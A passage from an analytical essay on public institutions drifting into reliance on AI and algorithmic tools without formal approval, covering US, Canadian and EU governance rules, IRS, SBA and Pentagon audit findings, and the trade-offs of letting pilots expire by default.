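Legara and her colleagues conclude that, besides a working model, an institution needs suitable data, qualified people to act on the results, funding after the pilot and a clear legal basis. They propose assessing these for each system before deciding whether it should stop, remain a pilot or go further. Two cases described by researchers at an education department's own AI centre cannot show how often projects stall for such reasons, but they do show decision points working. They also suggest that default conversion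 has a limit, because a teacher cannot start screening a whole class by opening a free account.

A project's official stage can also understate how far it is in use. About a dozen schools have used the photographic tool, which its developers place between internal validation and a limited pilot. If staff in those schools use its results to decide which children to refer, the tool is in de facto deployment there.

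### When staff choose not to use a tool

Even an approved tool may go unused. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) distinguishes an organisation's choice to obtain a tool from a professional's choice to consult it regularly. It treats reliance separately, measured by how often the professional replaces an initial judgement with the tool's recommendation. A hospital could therefore adopt software that its doctors ignore, and a doctor could consult it daily without ever changing her mind.

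Their team interviewed 16 people in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. Some avoided AI because they trusted their professional experience, worried that it would invent facts, or were unsure who would be liable for a mistake. A lawyer objected to computer-generated scores of a defendant's risk of reoffending because a defence team can cross-examine an expert but not a score. Some participants had become more positive about AI with exposure, particularly when their organisation supported the tool.

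The interviews are better evidence of why people hold back than of how many do. The researchers approached 58 people, many of whom they found through collaborators or the candidates' own articles about AI. All 16 who took part dealt with AI at least occasionally, and half did so every day. One said it was now "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work. Shame may stop some lawyers from using it and lead others to hide that they do, and a survey would record both groups as non-users.

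### Slow adoption and the share of decisions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think slow uptake is the normal pattern. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish new AI methods from the products built on them, and both from the much slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it.

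They argue that safety concerns slow adoption further, because nobody can easily foresee how a complex model will behave in every situation. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating the risk of crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none used the type of model behind today's chatbots. Regulation also holds back risky uses.

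One of their examples, the Epic Sepsis Model, fits this argument poorly. They cite it to show how testing misses errors in complex models, but its first version used one of the simple methods they describe and still spread to hundreds of hospitals. Old methods can spread quickly in a safety-critical field if they come as part of software the institution already has.

Narayanan and Kapoor also insist that adoption means use, not availability. A tool that is available will not necessarily soon become indispensable. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, although it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are now two years old, but the distinction still holds, because most people who try a tool do not reorganise their work around it.

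However, hours are a poor measure of how much decisions depend on a tool. If a caseworker spends an hour on each claim, including one minute reading a machine's summary, the summary takes up less than 2 per cent of her time but may still shape every claim she decides. An economist would find almost no productivity gain in that office, yet a claimant whose illness the summary omitted could lose a year's income.

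Official records can also understate use in the fields where Narayanan and Kapoor expect the most caution. American federal agencies told auditors that they had no record of face searches their staff had run, and the Department of Veterans Affairs could not count the clinicians using its chat tools to draft notes. These cases are consistent with slow adoption on average. A technology can take decades to transform medicine even if some clinics come to depend on it within months, but the average doesn't show which clinics those are.

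### Cases become known because they went wrong

The known cases in which a tool came into use without a proper decision are a poor sample of all the tools that could have done so, because public inquiries do not investigate software that staff briefly tried and abandoned. Suppose that staff start using 1,000 unapproved tools. They abandon 900 and come to depend on 100. Ten of those do serious harm, and journalists or courts uncover five. Someone who studied only those five would conclude that staff usually come to depend on the tools available to them and that those tools then do serious harm. In fact, staff came to depend on only 10 per cent of the tools, and only 10 per cent of those did serious harm.

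Famous cases exaggerate how often harm follows, but they can also create the opposite bias, because they leave out harm that nobody has traced to a tool. In the same example, five harmful tools remain undiscovered, and their failures are likely to be the hardest to notice.

To find out whether harm is more likely when a tool comes into use without a decision to adopt it, researchers would need to compare failure rates among tools that institutions approved and those they did not. Robodebt belongs in the first group, and it did more damage than most tools in the second could. Researchers could draw a random sample from an organisation's software logs, trace how each program came into use, and only then look for errors. The leaked Clearview data came closer to such a sample than the evidence from an inquiry does, because they included thousands of people who ran a few searches and did nothing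 with the results.

### Pulse oximeters: a good tool that spread before the evidence

A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines red and infrared light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Doctors and nurses use this estimate to decide who needs oxygen. Anaesthetists took it up quickly in the 1980s, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists had made it part of standard monitoring by 1990, before any large trial had shown that it saved lives.

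In a randomised trial of 20,802 surgical patients, published by Moller and colleagues in 1993, staff with oximeters detected far more episodes of low oxygen, but their patients did not have fewer complications overall or fewer deaths. Hospitals kept the device, and they were probably right to. If unnoticed oxygen loss killed one surgical patient in 10,000, about one such death would be expected in the group without oximeters, so even perfect prevention would have been impossible to distinguish from chance. Oximeters were also cheap and painless, and they gave a warning before a patient turned blue.

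A rule requiring proof of fewer deaths before adoption would have kept a valuable tool out of operating theatres for years. This is a real drawback of strict rules, and someone who studied only a collection of scandals would never find it.

The oximeter also had a fault that decades of routine use did little to correct. In 2020 Sjoding and colleagues compared its readings with arterial blood samples taken at almost the same time. When the oximeter showed an apparently safe oxygen level of 92 to 96 per cent, the true level was below 88 per cent in about 12 per cent of measurements from Black patients and 4 per cent of those from white patients. Jubran and Tobin had already reported less accurate readings in Black patients on ventilators in 1990. The error was hard to see on an ordinary ward, because a nurse who reads 94 per cent has little reason to order the arterial blood test that would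 show it was wrong.

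## Rules that require a decision before use

A government can require its agencies to decide whether to use a tool before they start using it, without demanding the kind of proof that would have kept pulse oximeters out of operating theatres. It may only require a named person to write down why the agency should use the tool. Several countries now have such rules for automated systems, and the table compares four kinds. Both American examples come from M-25-21, a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that set safeguards for high-impact AI.

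| Rule | What triggers it | Who must act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of uses (United States) | A yearly deadline | The agency's chief AI officer | The tool stays in use, unlisted |
| Assessment before use (Canada) | A system is about to go into service | The senior official running the programme | The system should not start |
| Limits on pilots (United States) | An agency wants to run a pilot without the full safeguards | The chief AI officer, who must certify the pilot | The safeguards apply, but a certified pilot has no fixed end date |
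| Change of purpose (European Union) | Someone puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use | Whoever changed the purpose | That person or organisation is breaking the law, perhaps without knowing it |

### Listing what is already in use

An inventory lets auditors and the public see that a tool exists and ask who approved it, but it doesn't require anyone to make a decision. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) told agencies to list AI that they were developing, piloting or using, or had retired since the last inventory. AI embedded in a larger product counts too, so a federal hospital would have to list a sepsis model that came with its record system.

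The instructions let an agency report twenty common office uses collectively, including summarising the key points of a long report and producing first drafts. If the benefits office were a federal agency, it could report its summarising tool this way, without listing it separately, unless an official had judged the use high-impact. Agencies also have to answer questions about testing, monitoring and appeals only for high-impact uses in full deployment. They have to include a pilot in the inventory, but they don't have to say there whether it has been tested.

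Agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, 70 per cent more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. Some of that growth could come from better reporting. The Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, listed 10 uses in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025. More than half of the 126 were left out of public reporting because they were too sensitive or counted as research, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO also found that the list was still missing some of the agency's AI uses.

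### Assessing a system before it starts

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers federal systems that assist or replace the judgement of officials who make administrative decisions. Before such a system goes into production, the senior official responsible for the programme must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. This questionnaire assigns the system one of four impact levels, ranging from brief, reversible effects on people to permanent ones.

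The level determines the safeguards. From the second level up, an expert must review the system. At the third, a person must make the final decision and the head of the department must approve the system. At the fourth, the approval must come from the Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that issued the directive. Officials must also update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change.

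The benefits office's tool would probably fall under a rule like this, because a summary of a disability claim assists an official's judgement. But the rule assumes that someone knows a system is about to go into production, as they would for a project with a budget and a launch date. The caseworker simply pasted a file into a website, and her manager didn't hear of the tool until it had been in use for months.

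In Canada, many tools seem never to go through the questionnaire. In 2024 a register compiled by the researcher Joanna Redden and her colleagues listed about 300 automated tools in the federal government, while departments had published fewer than twenty assessments. The gap overstates non-compliance, since some of the tools were older than the directive and others made no decisions about people. But outsiders could not easily tell which tools were exempt and which had been missed.

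### When a new purpose makes the user responsible

Under the European Union's AI Act, most duties for a high-risk system fall on its provider, usually the company that developed it and put it on the market. An organisation that only uses the system has lighter duties. Under Article 25(1)(c), however, a person or organisation legally becomes the provider if they change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one such as a chatbot, so that it becomes high-risk.

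The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing whether people qualify for essential public benefits. If the benefits office were in the EU and its caseworkers began using a general chatbot to judge claims, the office would become the provider of a high-risk system without writing any code. It would need a risk-management process, technical documentation, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements and an entry in an EU database. The chatbot's original supplier would have to give the office information, unless it had said clearly that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. Providers who breach their duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, though each member state decides how far fines apply to public bodies.

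Of the four rules, this one comes closest to covering function creep, because it applies to the use rather than the software. But it still depends on identifying when the purpose changed. The Act exempts AI that does only a preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. A summary that caseworkers check against the file might well qualify. Once they stop opening the file, the summary influences the decision and the exemption probably no longer holds, but no one could name the day that happened. The Act also defines a system's intended purpose by what the supplier wrote about it, so a change of purpose is harder to prove when the supplier advertises its product as suitable for anything.

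These duties are not yet in force. For the listed uses, they were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and postponed the duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). As passed in 2024, the Act also exempted most high-risk systems already in use when its duties began, unless their design later changed significantly, and gave public authorities until August 2030 to comply. Tools that institutions repurpose in the meantime could therefore avoid these duties for years.

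### The tax agency kept its models running

American agencies had until April 2026 to apply OMB's minimum practices to their high-impact uses. In September, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, who audits the IRS, reported on five high-impact uses that help the IRS choose which cases to work on. Two had no documented impact assessment, and the IRS had assessed the other three under guidance older than the memorandum, according to ExecutiveGov (2026).

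Four of the five also had no records of testing the data that went into them. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that staff said they had checked the data, and managers admitted that they had not made documenting the checks a priority. Without records, neither an auditor nor a new manager who inherits the model can tell whether the data was tested. The staff may be right that it was, and failing to record a test is a smaller fault than failing to run one. The models drew on a data warehouse whose web page advised users not to rely on it in place of the original systems for operational decisions. Choosing whom to audit is arguably an operational decision. An official who had to write down why the data suited that purpose would at least have had to address the warning.

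Five uses are too few to estimate how common such gaps are across the agency. The memorandum required agencies to stop any use that did not comply, but the IRS treated the missing assessments as late work, not as a reason to stop. It promised to finish them by November, seven months after the deadline, for uses it described as currently deployed, and it kept the models in service while staff worked on the assessments.

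Some of the delay came from the Treasury. As of July, IRS managers said they had received no Treasury guidance on how to apply the memorandum, and the IRS had issued its own policy only in February. Withdrawing the models could also have burdened the agency, which would have had to select cases some other way. Any rule that could require shutting off a tool people already depend on has this difficulty, because the officials who would have to shut it off are often the ones who would suffer from losing it.

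### A fraud pilot missing from the list

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, had trouble with AI inventories long before M-25-21. It used machine learning to look for fraud in pandemic loans from 2021, but officials told GAO they had never had any AI uses and that this tool was not AI, MeriTalk reported. Yet the agency kept an internal list of 21 AI uses in 2024. It published its first inventory in March 2026, two months after that year's deadline. Officials could not explain the lack of earlier inventories, and blamed poor records and staff turnover, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a May report on AI and small business programmes.

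In March 2025 the Small Business Administration (SBA) paused all its AI while it rewrote its policies. The pause was still in place in April 2026, with an exception for seven projects at or before the pilot stage. One of these was a pilot that used AI to report fraud. In January 2026 the agency signed a $300,000 Palantir contract, which federal records described as a fraud prevention "pilot and bootcamp".

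On 14 July the SBA (2026) announced a new phase that "formalizes" the pilot. Palantir's software would flag anomalies and possible fraud schemes in pandemic loans and produce leads for investigators. The agency also said it had suspended more than 150,000 borrowers in five states, barring them from further SBA loans, and had referred more than 560,000 to the Treasury for collection. It did not say how many of these suspensions and referrals came from the software. If 1 per cent of the referrals were mistaken, that would be at least 5,600 errors.

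The SBA's inspector general later found that the pilot was not in the agency's inventory. Timing may partly explain the omission, because agencies had to send their inventories to OMB in December, before the contract. But the SBA did not publish its inventory until March, and the instructions covered projects for which agencies were still buying software. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* reports that managers told the inspector general the pilot was not a high-impact use, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent.

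The managers' position has some basis. Under the memorandum's definition, a use is high-impact only if its output is a principal basis for a decision, and a lead that an investigator checks properly may not be one. However, OMB presumes that detecting fraud against government services is high-impact when it meets that condition, and officials who think a use doesn't meet it must say so in writing. The memorandum let the SBA's chief AI officer overrule the managers, but the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened its AI governance board. The inspector general disagreed with the managers, and the agency accepted all six of the resulting recommendations.

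The agency's leaders announced the expansion and the administrator defended it, so by the test used for the earlier cases this was not a simple default conversion. But they approved it without the assessment that might have shown how often the software was wrong. The pause may also have led the agency to start with a pilot, since it allowed new projects only at or before the pilot stage. Six months after the contract, the agency formalized the pilot and expanded it.

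### Guidance without a trigger at the Pentagon

OMB exempts the Defense Department from listing individual uses, and its memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems. The department relies on its own guidance, which includes six tenets of responsible AI, set out in 2021, that call for oversight, verification and monitoring. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review published on 14 October 2026, described the document containing the tenets as "a memo" rather than a department instruction.

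GAO asked officials about ten of more than 300 AI projects, including tools for identifying targets. Most had taken at least the first steps to follow the tenets. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so those three may find out later.

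A working council was supposed to help the parts of the department apply the guidance. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it had no charter setting out who should do what or how often it should meet, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The division that ran the council had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished. Officials said other work had taken priority, including writing guidance on generative AI.

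No project had to stop when the council stopped meeting, because none needed its consent to continue. Four parts of the department told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they had during the gap. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to issue a charter and deal with the staffing, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026). A charter would make another lapse less likely, but the council would still be able only to discuss projects, not to hold them up.

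### Whether a pilot ends by itself

OMB lets an agency run a pilot without the full safeguards on four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, though the memorandum sets no maximum length. The chief AI officer must certify the pilot and track it centrally. Where possible, the people it affects must be able to opt in or out, and the agency must apply the safeguards as far as is practicable. When an agency waives a safeguard for a system in full use, the chief AI officer must personally renew the waiver every year, but OMB does not say that a waiver lapses if it is not renewed.

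OMB's memorandum creates a council of chief AI officers that will close after five years unless OMB's director extends it. An agency could set a similar limit on its pilots, with access ending on a fixed date unless a named person renews it.

Whether a pilot continues or stops by default matters because people often miss reviews. Suppose a share g of pilots are worth keeping, and someone reviews each pilot on time with probability r and always decides correctly. Keeping a bad tool does harm H, and losing a good one forfeits benefit B. If pilots continue unless someone stops them, the expected loss from missed reviews is (1 − r)(1 − g)H per pilot. If pilots stop unless someone renews them, it is (1 − r)gB. For the same r, expiry has the lower expected loss only when H/B is greater than g/(1 − g). If 80 per cent of pilots are worth keeping, expiry is better only when a bad tool does more than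 four times as much harm as a good one does good.

The value of r is unlikely to be the same under both rules, which weakens the apparent case for letting most pilots run on. If access is about to end, the staff who like the tool will press for a review. If access continues by default, the people with most reason to want a review are those the tool harms, and a claimant may not know the tool exists. Suppose 90 per cent of pilots get a review under expiry and 30 per cent without it. The expected losses are then 0.08B with expiry and 0.14H without it, so the loss is lower with expiry whenever a bad tool does more than about 57 per cent as much harm as a good one does good. The percentages are invented, but they show that expiry is useful mainly because it gives someone a reason to hold the review.

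Expiry also has weaknesses. Renewal can become routine, as it did at NASA when a manager waived the launch constraint on the O-rings for six flights in a row. The expiry date also has to come before people depend on the tool. The four health systems that could not switch off their sepsis alerts for a comparison would probably not have let them expire. Finally, a reviewer needs to know what result would count as failure, which the Metropolitan Police had not decided before its facial recognition trials.

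Many agencies plan for a pilot to succeed and say little about what happens if it doesn't. In FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*, an IRS official describes a pilot in which an AI agent reads taxpayers' letters, summarises them and builds a case for an employee to decide. He stressed that a person would make the judgements, and he expects the tool to spread to other parts of the agency "once it's tested and proven to be successful". He may be right, but if the tests are inconclusive, an expiry date would end the pilot unless the agency decided to continue it.

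### The case against approval steps

People who run technology projects have good reasons to dislike such rules. Experts whom GAO consulted for its May report named a cumbersome process for authorising new technology as a barrier to using AI. The SBA's review of its AI policies had lasted 13 months by April 2026, and nobody could benefit from its paused tools in that time. The harm from such a delay is easy to overlook because auditors don't report on the loans that an agency could have processed sooner.

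Officials can also complete the required paperwork without thinking about the system. An agency that needs an impact assessment by November will produce one, even if the tired official who fills in the questionnaire learns nothing about the system. If IRS staff had already checked their data, some of the new documents will only record that earlier work.

The third objection, and the most awkward for this account, is that slow approval may lead staff to use tools that need no approval, which would make default conversion more likely. Project NANDA found that workers at most companies used personal AI tools, while far fewer companies had bought official ones, which suggests that this happens on a large scale. A strict rule for official tools could then lead an institution to document those tools thoroughly while missing the ones that matter more.

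A partial answer is to make approval quick and easy where the stakes are low. An office could let any team try a tool for 60 days if it sends one person an email naming the task, the data and the end date. The first caseworker could have written that email in five minutes, and her supervisor would have learned that medical records were about to be sent outside the office. The full assessment could wait until someone proposed to rely on the tool for decisions. OMB's instruction to streamline approval for closely related uses takes a similar approach. Staff are also less likely to go elsewhere if the institution offers a decent tool, though the Department of Veterans Affairs did this and still lost track of what clinicians used it for.

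Administrators can also check the inventory without relying on staff to report themselves. They can take a random sample of the AI services that appear in network logs and count how many are listed. If only half are, the inventory is missing roughly half of the services that staff reach through the office network. This check would have found the benefits office's website, but not a caseworker using her own phone.

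The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues that inventories and risk assessments matter a great deal to public trust in government AI. If so, they would help adoption as well as slow it. The argument is plausible, but it applies only to records the public can read.

### Do such rules change outcomes?

The inspectors general and GAO checked whether agencies had the right documents, staff and meetings, and found that agencies often broke or stretched the rules. They did not measure whether tools with assessments made fewer mistakes than tools without them, so there is little evidence about what happens when an agency follows the rules.

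Scrutiny seems to change behaviour. After ignoring the requirement for years, the SBA published its first inventory two months before GAO reported on it. The IRS introduced standard checks on data quality on 13 July, about two months before its inspector general's report. In both cases an audit seems a more likely cause than the deadline in the rule, although the timing could be a coincidence. Both changes are also procedural, so a taxpayer whom a model wrongly selects for a tax audit benefits only if somebody finds an error in the data and corrects it.

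The school system's reviewers are better evidence that a decision point can affect what an institution does, because they held back a reading test until the developers had settled who would see a child's score. But nobody knows whether the delay helped the children. A government could test whether assessment rules help in general by introducing one in some randomly chosen departments a year before the others, then comparing complaints, reversed decisions and errors found in a sample of files. It would also have to count abandoned projects, including any that would have been good.

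It would also help if agencies published how many assessments led them to change or drop a system. If none ever did, officials might be approving everything they saw, or the rule might be discouraging bad proposals before anyone wrote them down. Reading a few of the assessments would probably show which.
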